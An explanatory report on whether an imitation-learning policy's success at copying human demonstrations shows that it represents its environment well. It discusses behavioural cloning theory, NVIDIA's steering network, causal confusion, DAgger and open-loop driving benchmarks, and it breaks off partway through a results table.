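# Does success at imitating human behaviour show that an AI system represents its environment well?

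## What judging a representation by imitation means

Imitation learning is a family of methods for building AI systems from recordings of someone, usually a person, doing a task. A company building a self-driving car can record camera images during a drive along with the driver's steering. A robotics laboratory can move a mechanical arm by remote control and store each image with the matching movement. A computer then searches for a rule that produces the recorded action from the recorded image. The same procedure can be applied to game moves and questionnaire answers. When a system copies people closely, its developers often conclude that it takes in its surroundings much as people do, or at least well enough for the job. Whether that follows depends on what close imitation requires, which is partly a matter of elementary mathematics.

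### The terms

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and the actions an expert took. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. This is supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the method assumes the expert acts optimally and the demonstrations are sufficient to infer the correct action. They are not sufficient if, for example, a driver brakes because she hears a siren but the log contains only images.

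A network computes its output in stages, and the numbers it computes midway are its representation of the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) split the network into two steps, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ turns the input X into an internal code Z and f₂ turns Z into the output. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network turns a camera image of a living room into the robot's state on a simplified floor plan, and that state is enough to determine the robot's motion. The part that turns images into the code is called the encoder. Developers often reuse an encoder trained for another purpose and freeze it, so that later training doesn't change it.

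An open-loop test uses recorded data. The policy receives a frame from a recorded drive and predicts a steering angle, and the tester measures how far the prediction is from the driver's own choice. That difference is the imitation error. The prediction does not affect the next frame, which still comes from the human's drive. In a closed-loop test the policy steers, so an error that takes the car twenty centimetres towards the kerb also changes the next image. Each closed-loop attempt is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is the success rate. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) builds its survey of learning robots around this loop, because a robot's actions change what it can observe before its next decision. The loop can also bring distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. For example, careful drivers seldom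 go near the kerb, so the recordings hold few images from there.

Researchers can also examine the representation itself. A probe is a small model trained to read a fact about the environment from a representation. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron predicted very well whether the reviewer was pleased, so a probe could recover the reviewer's mood from that neuron alone. An intervention is a deliberate change to a representation or an input, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the review network, researchers could fix that neuron at its "pleased" value and check whether the network's text becomes positive.

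A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not in general. If road crews had put an orange cone beside every obstacle in the recordings, the rule "brake for cones" would match the driver perfectly, but it would fail when a fallen tree had no cone beside it.

### The inference in steps

The reasoning from imitation to representation runs like this:

1. The system reproduces what people do in some situation.
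2. People do it by perceiving X, say an obstacle in the road.
3. So the system represents X.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the second premise is about people and the conclusion is about a machine. To make the argument work, we could add the premise that nothing other than X predicts the action in the data the developers used to score the system. The code must then carry at least the part of X that the action depends on. Without that premise, the system could predict the action from the cone instead.

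Li and colleagues do not assume that perfect accuracy on a task implies a world model. In this report, a world model is a representation of the environment's states and how they change, which the system uses. Their own definition is looser and covers only the current state. A program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, and they consider it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Other researchers do judge world models by behaviour. I think the lookup table shows that accurate prediction is possible in principle without a world model, but this settles little about systems in practice. Nobody could write such a table for city traffic, so a network that drives well there must be using a more compact method.

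The word "represents" also covers three claims that people often confuse. The first, presence, is that the code contains information about the obstacle, which a probe can read out. The second, use, is that the policy's output depends on that information, so intervening on it changes the braking. The third, sufficiency, is that the code contains enough information for the policy to act well in situations unlike the training data, which only a test in such situations can show.

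One of these can easily hold without another. An encoder may record the colour of every parked car with no effect on the steering, so the information is present but not used. The review network is a disputed case, because a later paper questioned how much the "pleased" neuron contributes to the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues call that paper's results unclear. In the cone example, the information is used but not sufficient. A low imitation error on recorded data is limited evidence of use. The policy computes its output from the code, so the code must hold something that predicts the action, but the low error doesn't show what that is.

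Failure to imitate is also unreliable evidence that a system represents its environment badly. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (Shcherba, Abel and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with a simulated robot hand that turns a cube to a target position. The researchers trained policies to copy an expert policy that read the true state of the simulation. The best copy that worked from images succeeded in under 1% of attempts. A copy that received the full true state also failed, even though it had a perfect description of the scene and no images to interpret. When the researchers instead kept the expert and trained only a network to estimate its missing inputs from images, the success rate was 79%, so the images evidently held enough information for the task.

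### What a perfect score guarantees

Write X for the observation, A for the demonstrator's action and Z = f(X) for the code. The policy receives only Z and gives each possible action a probability q(a|Z). A standard loss for behavioural cloning, which both Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, and Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, use, is the average of −log q(A|Z) over the demonstrations. The less probability the policy gave to what the driver did, the larger the penalty. That average splits into two parts:

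average loss = H(A|Z) + D

The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows Z. The term D measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from the true frequencies of each action given Z. It is never negative, and ideal training brings it to zero, so H(A|Z) is the lowest loss that any policy can reach with that code. Since the encoder computes Z from X alone, Z cannot hold anything about the action that X lacks:

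H(A|Z) ≥ H(A|X)

The difference between the two sides is I(A;X|Z), the information X gives about the action beyond what Z already gives. It is zero exactly when A is independent of X given Z on the training distribution. A perfect score is therefore a loss of H(A|X), and it means that Z keeps everything in X that helps predict the action on that data. We can't infer from it whether Z represents the rest of the environment's state.

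Nobody knows H(A|X) for real drivers. Two people facing the same amber light may do different things, so some loss remains even with a flawless code, and a developer cannot tell from the score alone how much of that loss comes from variation in human behaviour. The siren creates a further problem. As Yu notes, when the demonstrator acts on private information that the learner never receives, the learner can only aim to match the pattern of actions as it appears from the recordings, which differs from the policy the demonstrator followed.

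A two-bit example shows what the bound permits. One bit records whether an obstacle blocks the road, and the other whether a pedestrian stands on the pavement. The bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the observation carries two bits of information. The driver brakes only for the obstacle, so H(A|X) = 0. A code that keeps both bits can reach a loss of 0, but so can a code that keeps only the obstacle bit, since the obstacle determines the action. A probe for the pedestrian would do no better than chance on the obstacle-only code. A code that kept only the pedestrian bit would leave a loss of one bit, so the imitation loss would reveal that omission. More recordings of the same driver on the same streets would never distinguish the complete code from the obstacle-only code. The difference would matter if the car had to anticipate a person stepping off the kerb.

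If the cone appears in the recordings exactly when the obstacle does, a code that keeps only the cone also reaches 0, even though it leaves out the obstacle the driver was braking for.

Shcherba and colleagues derive a version of the same point for continuous movements. They can train their estimator to reduce either the error in its estimate of the state or the error in the action that the frozen expert produces from that estimate. For a small state error e, the action loss is approximately the average of eᵀJᵀJe, where J lists how strongly each component of the action responds to each entry of the state. Errors that leave the action unchanged add little or nothing to this loss. For the hand with the cube, the estimator supplies 36 numbers and the expert returns 16, so at any one moment errors in at least 20 independent directions add nothing to the approximate loss. Those directions vary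 as the hand moves, so training over many moments penalizes errors in more directions.

There are good reasons to discard information like this. On a task in which a robot arm balances a tray, an estimator trained only on state errors succeeded 29% of the time. Gradually shifting weight from state errors to action errors during training raised that to 64%. The estimate had to be accurate where errors affect control. By contrast, Chen and colleagues examined an encoder that had learned, without any actions, to tell frames of the platform game CoinRun apart. Their sensitivity maps showed that it responded mainly to the shape of the background and less to obstacles and gold, which matter far more to a player. So for one fixed task, it makes sense to want a code to be relevant to the action, but this is a much narrower property than representing the environment well.

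### An ordering of codes by what they preserve

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, provides a scale for saying how much narrower. It usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the rewards. A state abstraction is a code that merges some states into one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five types according to what two states must have in common to be merged. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), restates the definitions and theorems. In the table, the value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it.

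| What merged states must share | Does planning with the code always find the best policy? |
|---|---|
| The best action | No |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The value of every action, given the best choices afterwards | Yes |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The reward for every action, and the probabilities of moving into each group of merged states | Yes |

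The types are nested: a code that satisfies any row also satisfies all the rows above it. The bottom row preserves the environment's dynamics.

The top row has a "No" because a code that keeps the best action can express the best policy, but someone planning with only the code may fail to find it. States with the same best action may differ greatly in value, and a planner that treats them as one gets an imprecise account of where each action leads. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives the example of a small grid world whose states have a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The best action depends only on the horizontal position. A code that also preserves the value of that action needs the vertical position, and one that preserves the values of all the actions needs the colour too, because colour affects the value of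 an action that a good player never takes. When standard planning methods use the smallest code, horizontal position only, on new grids of the same kind, they produce a policy that is worse than the best one.

Imitation tests only the top row, because the loss contains the demonstrator's actions and no information about rewards, values or the results of other choices. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, a code only has to separate states whose best actions differ to reach the lowest possible loss. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the code has to preserve them. An exception is a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, but not always. How often she chooses each action partly reflects the differences in value, and a policy that matches those frequencies exactly needs a code that keeps this information. Human recordings may well contain some of it.

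An encoder that looks poor by the standard of imitation may also still carry information about value. Chen and colleagues plotted the codes that one encoder gave to frames from seven expert runs of CoinRun. The codes grouped readily by the return the expert could expect from that point, but not by the expert's action. Chen and colleagues suggest that returns depend on coarse features, such as closeness to the far wall, while the choice between left and right can depend on a few degrees of heading. A two-dimensional plot of seven runs is slight evidence.

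The bottom row is even harder to establish, because the recordings may not determine the dynamics. A driver who always turns left at a fork leaves the same log whether the road on the right is faster or closed. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which any learner that only sees demonstrations, however many, must in the worst case do worse than the best policy. With a single informative trial of an action, the learner can match the best policy. Yu also compares a policy that predicts the action directly with one that first predicts the future and then infers an action from it. With ideal training on the same demonstrations, both produce the same distribution of actions, so an imitation score cannot be used to tell which one predicts the future. There are proofs that competence across a wide enough range of goals requires a world model, but matching one demonstrator's choices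 on one set of recordings is a much weaker requirement than such competence.

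## A network that learned to steer, and the brake lamp experiment

In 2016 a group at the chip company NVIDIA used recordings of people driving to train a neural network to steer a car. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, reported that it could keep a real car in its lane for most of an ordinary drive. They also claimed that the network had learned to detect useful road features, such as the road's outline, even though it learned only from human steering and nobody had labelled roads for it. The driving result is solid for what it covers, but the evidence for the claim about the network's representation is much weaker.

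ALVINN, a network built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 to steer a converted Chevrolet van, was a precursor of this approach. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a first version with only 29 units between input and output, which drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. That version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct turn, rather than by imitating a driver. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that ALVINN could learn to control the van in under five minutes from a human driver's reactions.

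### How NVIDIA trained and tested its network

NVIDIA's drivers collected about 72 hours of recordings, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. The engineers kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. They expressed the steering as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, so the value is zero when driving straight and grows as the turn tightens. The policy was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and maps where each filter's pattern occurs. Five layers of these feature maps lead into three more layers, which output the predicted 1/r. Training reduced the squared difference between this prediction and a target.

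For the original images, the target was the driver's own steering. Those images held few examples of returning to the middle of the lane, so a network trained on them alone would slowly drift off the road. Pomerleau had already warned that a network needs to be shown how to recover from a mistake. The NVIDIA group created the missing examples by adding two cameras, to the left and right of the central one, which gave the views from an off-centre car. The engineers produced other shifts and rotations by warping the images, assuming that everything below the horizon was flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. For each altered image, they calculated the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and direction in two seconds.

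So human steering was not quite the only training signal. Many of the targets came from geometry and carried information about the car's position in its lane. Shifting an image also changes the correct steering while the weather, light and traffic stay the same, which favours cues about the car's position over cues that merely correlate with bends. This makes it more likely that the network learned something about roads, but some of the credit belongs to the engineers' corrections rather than to imitation.

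The first test took place in a simulator made from recorded video of about 100 miles of driving. The simulator gives the network a frame, moves a virtual car according to the steering that comes back, and warps the next frame to show the view from the car's new position. If the car strays more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counts a human intervention and puts the car back. The group assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and defined autonomy as a percentage of driving time:

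autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. This is a closed-loop test of steering, but the other vehicles in the video move as they did in the recording, whatever the virtual car does.

On the road, the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a multi-lane highway without anyone taking over. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as in the simulator, a person steering the other 2% of the time would have taken over about twelve times an hour.

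The road test is better evidence about the representation than a low steering error on recordings would be. The network received one image at a time and no record of its earlier steering, so it could not simply repeat its last action. To hold the lane, it had to extract a signal that tracked the car's position from each image, including views produced by its own steering. But a network that encoded only the desired curvature would have driven just as well, so the test doesn't show whether this one represented a road, let alone the cars and people on it.

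### What the pictures of the network show

To support the claim about road features, Bojarski and colleagues published pictures of the feature maps in the first two layers for two camera images. The maps for an unpaved road clearly show its outline. The maps for a forest with no road look mostly like noise, which the group interpreted as the network finding nothing useful.

Two images are very few, and these layers are an odd place to look for a road. A filter in the first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels. Given the filter sizes and spacing in the paper, one value in the second layer depends on a patch of the image 13 pixels square. Both layers can therefore respond only to small patterns, such as a change from dark to light, and the person looking at the map joins these into an outline. The camera image already contains that outline, so we should expect it to still be visible one or two layers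 later. A filter that responded to any sharp edge would produce a clean outline for a road with clear borders and clutter for a forest full of leaves. The pictures fit simple edge detection as well as they fit the group's explanation.

A year later the company ran a better experiment. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of an image that the steering depended on. Their method averages the feature maps in each of the five convolutional layers. It then enlarges the average from the deepest layer to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the size of the input image. The resulting mask is bright wherever all the layers are active. In their examples the mask highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a street without markings it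 highlighted the parked cars, and elsewhere the grass at the side of the road. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, and as far as the group knew, the training data had never included a vehicle of that kind.

However, the method computes the mask only from the activity of the convolutional layers, without using the steering output. If someone replaced the weights of the last three layers with random numbers, the car would steer nonsensically but the mask would be exactly the same. The mask alone can therefore show which parts of the image activate the filters, but not whether those parts affect the steering.

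The group closed most of this gap with an intervention. They widened each highlighted region by 30 pixels and slid these regions sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. Then they slid the background while leaving the highlighted regions in place. They measured the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images. Sliding the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as sliding the whole image did, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect.

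This is good evidence that the network uses those regions, since its steering depends on where they are and much less on everything else. It is weaker evidence for the group's further conclusion that the network "learns to recognize relevant objects on the road". A parked car and a painted line both put a strong edge near the limit of the drivable surface, so a network that steered by such edges would pass the same test without distinguishing cars from paint. The experiment also lacks a comparison with regions of the same size chosen more simply, for example by an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any learning.

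### Would an untrained network look the same?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made that kind of comparison for a family of methods that produce saliency maps, which are pictures of which parts of an input matter to a network's output. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it must change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the answers, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

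Some popular methods failed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomized. Maps that show how strongly each pixel affects the output did change, as did those from a method called GradCAM. With two other methods, the values in the maps changed, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after much of the network had been randomized. An edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to several of the saliency maps.

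The researchers could explain the resemblance in a very small network, with one layer and a single random 3 by 3 filter. The map's value at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter positions are active. In a uniform patch of the image, the same positions are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge, the active positions change, so the edge appears in the map even though the network has learned nothing.

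Adebayo and colleagues didn't test NVIDIA's mask, and Bojarski and colleagues reported no untrained control in either of their papers. I think the 2016 pictures would probably have failed one, since random filters of that size respond to edges too. I'm less sure about the later mask. In one example image, it doesn't highlight a nearly horizontal line belonging to a pedestrian crossing, which a plain edge detector would have marked. This is only one image, but it is useful evidence because in most road scenes the strongest edges are also the ones a driver needs.

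*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the randomization tests depends on the data as well as the method. When its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method can appear to ignore the network simply because every test image contains one obvious object. The check is still in use, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

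ALVINN came closer to having a control. Pomerleau trained the network on roads of one fixed width and again on roads of varying widths, then compared the internal units. With a fixed width, a typical unit responded to whole roads in one to three positions. With varying widths, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of a road, and was combined with others that responded to the right edge. Since the two networks had the same structure, the difference must have come from what they learned. Pomerleau also replaced the readings from the van's laser range finder with a constant picture of an empty scene. The driving did not get noticeably worse, although the weights showed that the network used the range finder. Inspecting the weights therefore gave a different impression of how much the sensor mattered than changing its input did.

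### The brake lamp

An intervention like NVIDIA's can show which part of an image determines a policy's output, but not that the same part determined what the human did. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the difference with two policies trained on the same drives. One receives an image that includes the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the lamp is already on. The lamp predicts braking very well in the recordings, but only because braking turns it on.

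The lamp story is an illustration, and the actual experiments used simpler tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the ordinary observations and another on observations that also included the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

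Every policy reached a near-zero imitation error on held-out demonstrations. When the policies acted for themselves, those with the ordinary observations approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that could also see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action had a lower imitation error but also a lower score, so choosing between the two policies by their error on recorded data would have selected the worse one.

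De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without the car's recent path as an input.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

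The collision and intervention counts varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratios mean little, but all three driving measures favour the policy that predicted worse. (Standard driving benchmarks, which supply a car's speed and recent path, have a closely related problem.)

The extra input can also be there without researchers planting it. In ordinary Pong the score is on the screen, and *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) found that cloned policies relied on it. A policy trained with the score visible played badly when the researchers covered it, while one trained with the score covered played well either way.

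### The lamp in numbers

A small calculation shows how a policy can imitate a driver closely and still drive badly. Suppose that at each step an obstacle appears, or an existing one disappears, with probability 0.1. The driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The brake lamp shows whether the driver braked one step earlier, and the policy brakes exactly when the lamp is lit.

In the recorded data, the situation is unchanged from the previous step 90% of the time. This policy is right on all of those steps and wrong on the rest, when an obstacle has just appeared or disappeared. It therefore scores 90% even though it misses every new obstacle at the moment it appears. A tester who scored only the steps where the situation had changed would find an accuracy of zero, without letting the policy drive.

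When the policy does drive, the lamp shows the policy's own last action. If it isn't braking, the lamp is dark, so it doesn't brake at the next step either, and the lamp stays dark. It repeats its first action forever. Say that the first action was correct, and let pₜ be the probability that the action is still correct t steps later. It will be correct at the next step if it is correct now and nothing changes, or if it is wrong now and the obstacle's status flips:

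pₜ₊₁ = 0.9 pₜ + 0.1 (1 − pₜ)

Starting from p₀ = 1, this gives

pₜ = ½ (1 + 0.8ᵗ)

The accuracy is 90% after one step, 82% after two, 66% after five and about 55% after ten. With more steps it approaches 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Training can settle on the lamp, even though the obstacle predicts the braking perfectly, because lamps are easier to pick out of an image than obstacles. In this toy world, an ideal learner would prefer the obstacle, since a code that holds it leaves no uncertainty about each action, while a lamp-only code leaves about 0.47 bits. But suppose the network's best obstacle detector is right only 85% of the time, with errors that are independent of the lamp. If the lamp is dark and the detector reports an obstacle, the chance that it has caught a new obstacle is proportional to 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the chance of a false alarm on a clear road is proportional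 to 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The false alarm is more likely, so the most accurate prediction is not to brake. With the lamp lit, the same calculation makes continued braking the most accurate prediction.

On the recordings, then, the best rule for combining the lamp and the detector is to always follow the lamp. The obstacle would have no effect on this policy's braking, even though a probe could read it from the policy's representation with 85% accuracy. Removing the lamp forces the policy to rely on the detector, which lowers its score on the recordings from 90% to 85% but raises its long-run accuracy on the road from 50% to 85%.

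The outcome depends on whether the network can read the scene more reliably than the lamp predicts the driver's action. With a detector that was right 95% of the time, the network would rely on the scene instead of the lamp. This suggests that better vision should make the problem less common, though a faster camera would make it more common. If the recordings had ten times as many frames per second, the driver's action would change from one frame to the next about a tenth as often, and copying the lamp would be right about 99% of the time.

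One of ALVINN's inputs posed the same risk as the brake lamp. It indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of the network's outputs indicated the same for the current image. Because the two values are almost always equal, Pomerleau expected the network to copy the input to the output. He therefore set that input at random early in training, and supplied the true value only once the network had learned to work out the answer from the image.

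### Finding the real cause

The recordings may not contain enough information to distinguish the driver's reasons from things that merely correlate with them. In the MountainCar task, de Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each input carried about the demonstrator's action. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.65. A standard statistical remedy is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. In this task, every input added almost nothing, because the previous state and action largely determine the current state. This method would therefore identify no causes of the action.

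Their own remedy starts by treating each input variable as either a cause or not, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities for n variables. They train a single network on all of these by blanking out a random selection of inputs for each example and telling the network which ones are missing. The trained network can then act as the policy for any selection. They tried two kinds of intervention to find the right selection.

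In the first, the policy plays the game with different selections, and the selections that earn higher scores become more probable. This worked within tens of attempts on MountainCar and the hopping robot, where the researchers confirmed that the method had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Compared with policies that used the same compression, the method recovered all the performance lost to the extra number in Pong and UpNDown, and some of it in Enduro.

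In the second method, the researchers collect situations in which the different selections lead to the most different actions, and ask the demonstrator what to do. For the car, this would mean lighting the lamp on an empty road and seeing whether the driver brakes. Asking the demonstrator helped on MountainCar and the hopping robot but not on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the demonstrator only roughly predicts a good score.

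Both versions need inputs that separate the cause from the distraction. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 with the first version and from −140 to −165 with the second. They also acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in fairly simple artificial settings.

When neither test drives nor an expert is available, training can still make it harder for a policy to rely on a single cue. *Object-Aware Regularization* hides randomly chosen objects from the policy during training. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, this raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's. In the driving simulator CARLA, the share of successful drives rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, but only from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles. Hiding objects at random may also help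 for reasons unrelated to learning causes, and the policy can't learn from it which objects the demonstrator cared about.

### Compounding error and DAgger

A policy can go wrong in this way even without a lamp. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If its mistakes did not affect which situations it met later, it would make about Tε of them in T steps. But a mistake can put the policy in a situation the expert never met, where it has not learned what to do and may err again. This is called compounding error, and it can raise the expected number of mistakes to as much as T²ε.

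One of the cited examples has the same mathematics as the lamp. With ε = 0.1, the lamp policy makes about 3.2 mistakes in ten steps and 48 in a hundred. If errors didn't affect later steps, it would make 1 and 10. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rare. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.055 in ten steps and 4.7 in a hundred, so a drive ten times as long has about 86 times as many mistakes. On recorded data, this policy's accuracy would be 99.9%.

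Their solution is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one policy makes a number of mistakes proportional to T rather than T². The rate depends on how well the best single policy of the chosen type can fit the pooled data, so DAgger can't fix a network that is unable to interpret the scene at all.

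In the lamp example, the first round is enough. While the lamp policy drives, the lamp is stuck, and over a long drive it matches the correct action only half the time. If there is as much new data as old, copying the lamp is right on about 70% of the combined data. The detector, at 85%, is now more accurate, so the retrained policy should use it.

DAgger needs an expert's answers, which are hard to collect for driving. People are not good at saying how they would steer a car that they are not steering, and letting a bad policy drive in traffic to collect their answers is dangerous. NVIDIA avoided this by warping images to show the network situations it might get itself into, and using geometry instead of an expert to calculate the correct steering. That helps when the car is in the wrong part of the lane, but it would not stop a network from relying on the brake lamp. DAgger can also need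 many expert answers. When de Haan and colleagues gave it observations that included the previous action, it needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to do well.

Compounding error also makes it harder to infer from a crash that a policy represents the road badly. A policy may represent the road well and still crash because it has never had an example of what to do half a metre from the kerb. From outside, this looks the same as the lamp policy crashing because it ignores the road. One way to tell the two apart would be to freeze the encoder and retrain only the later layers on what the expert would do in the situations where the policy failed. If the driving recovers, the encoder already had the necessary information.

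### Cups and bowls in 2025

Robots trained with recent methods still show the same confusion. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup and put it under a machine. If a bowl always stood beside the cup in the demonstrations, the robot could learn to go to the place beside the bowl, and then it could not make coffee once the bowl was gone. They report this failure for existing methods meant to prevent it, which randomly alter the images, pick out known objects, or use models pretrained on large collections of images and text.

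Better vision would not be enough here. In the lamp example, a good detector eventually outperforms the lamp because the lamp is sometimes wrong. But a bowl that is always beside the cup, like the cone beside every obstacle, is a perfectly reliable cue, so the data give no reason to prefer the cup.

Dai and colleagues get the missing information from the teacher. While demonstrating, the teacher puts physical markers on the objects that matter and says aloud what she is doing, and training uses both to filter the images. The robot doesn't need the markers after training. In simulation and on a real arm, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with the alternative methods, especially in arrangements they had not met before. Moving the bowl between demonstrations would supply some of the same information, but the teacher would have to realize that the bowl might be a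 problem.

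## Matching recorded human driving without looking at the road

Developers of camera-based driving systems commonly test them on nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 drives, mostly in Boston and Singapore. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, and the recording cars carried cameras on all sides as well as LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. In the planning test, a system receives the recording up to some moment and predicts the car's position at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. The tester compares these six points with the path the human drove. The error at each point is the straight-line distance in metres, usually called the L2 error:

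L2 = √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²)

where (x̂, ŷ) is the predicted position and (x, y) the recorded one. A second score, the collision rate, comes from placing a box the size of the car at each predicted point and checking whether it overlaps another road user. The test is open-loop, so the other road users move exactly as they did on the day.

Two systems from 2023 made this test prominent. UniAD combines detection, tracking, mapping and the prediction of other road users' movements in one network that ends in a planner. It won the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, although *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that its developers had validated it only open-loop. VAD represents lanes and road users as compact sets of lines and points instead of a dense grid.

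Both groups built their perception modules to serve the planner, so a lower planning error looked like evidence that the modules worked. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) write in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that one motive for the whole approach is to evaluate perception "as a means to an end". The reasoning has some appeal, because it seems impossible to predict a driver's path through traffic to within 40 centimetres without knowing where the road and the traffic are.

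### Two ways of averaging the error

Scores from different papers should be compared with care because the error isn't always calculated the same way. According to *ActiveAD* (2024), UniAD's developers report the error at exactly one, two and three seconds, while VAD's developers follow an earlier planner, ST-P3, and report the average of all errors up to each of those times. Both groups use the mean of their three numbers as the headline figure.

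Suppose a predicted path is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres at six points half a second apart. UniAD's method averages the errors at one, two and three seconds, which gives (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2)/3 = 0.67 metres. VAD's method first averages all the errors up to each of those times, which gives 0.15, 0.325 and 0.567 metres, and then averages those three results to get 0.35 metres for the same path.

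UniAD's published error is 1.03 metres, and that of VAD's larger version, VAD-Base, is 0.37. Many tables print these side by side, but the two papers average their errors differently. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, lists UniAD at 0.69 metres by VAD's method, so about half of the apparent gap comes from the averaging. *GraphAD* (2024) lists VAD at 1.22 metres by UniAD's method, which is worse than UniAD, but this figure is almost certainly for a different version of VAD. VAD-Base has an average error of 0.17 metres over its first two points, so its error at exactly one second can be at most 0.34, whereas *GraphAD* reports 0.54.

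### Twenty-one numbers

In May 2023 a group at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested how much of the score depended on perception at all. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a network that received no camera images and no LiDAR. Its input was 21 numbers:

- the car's position and heading at four recent moments (12 numbers)
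- its velocity forwards, sideways and in rotation (3)
- its acceleration in the same three senses (3)
- a command to turn left, go straight or turn right (3, of which one is 1 and the others 0)

The first eighteen inputs make up the ego status. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 283,000 adjustable weights, and it outputs six positions and headings. The group trained it on a single graphics card. They scored it with ST-P3's program, so its figures are comparable with VAD's but not with the 1.03 metres for UniAD in the same table.

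| Input | Average L2 error (m) | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent path only | 0.97 | 0.49% |
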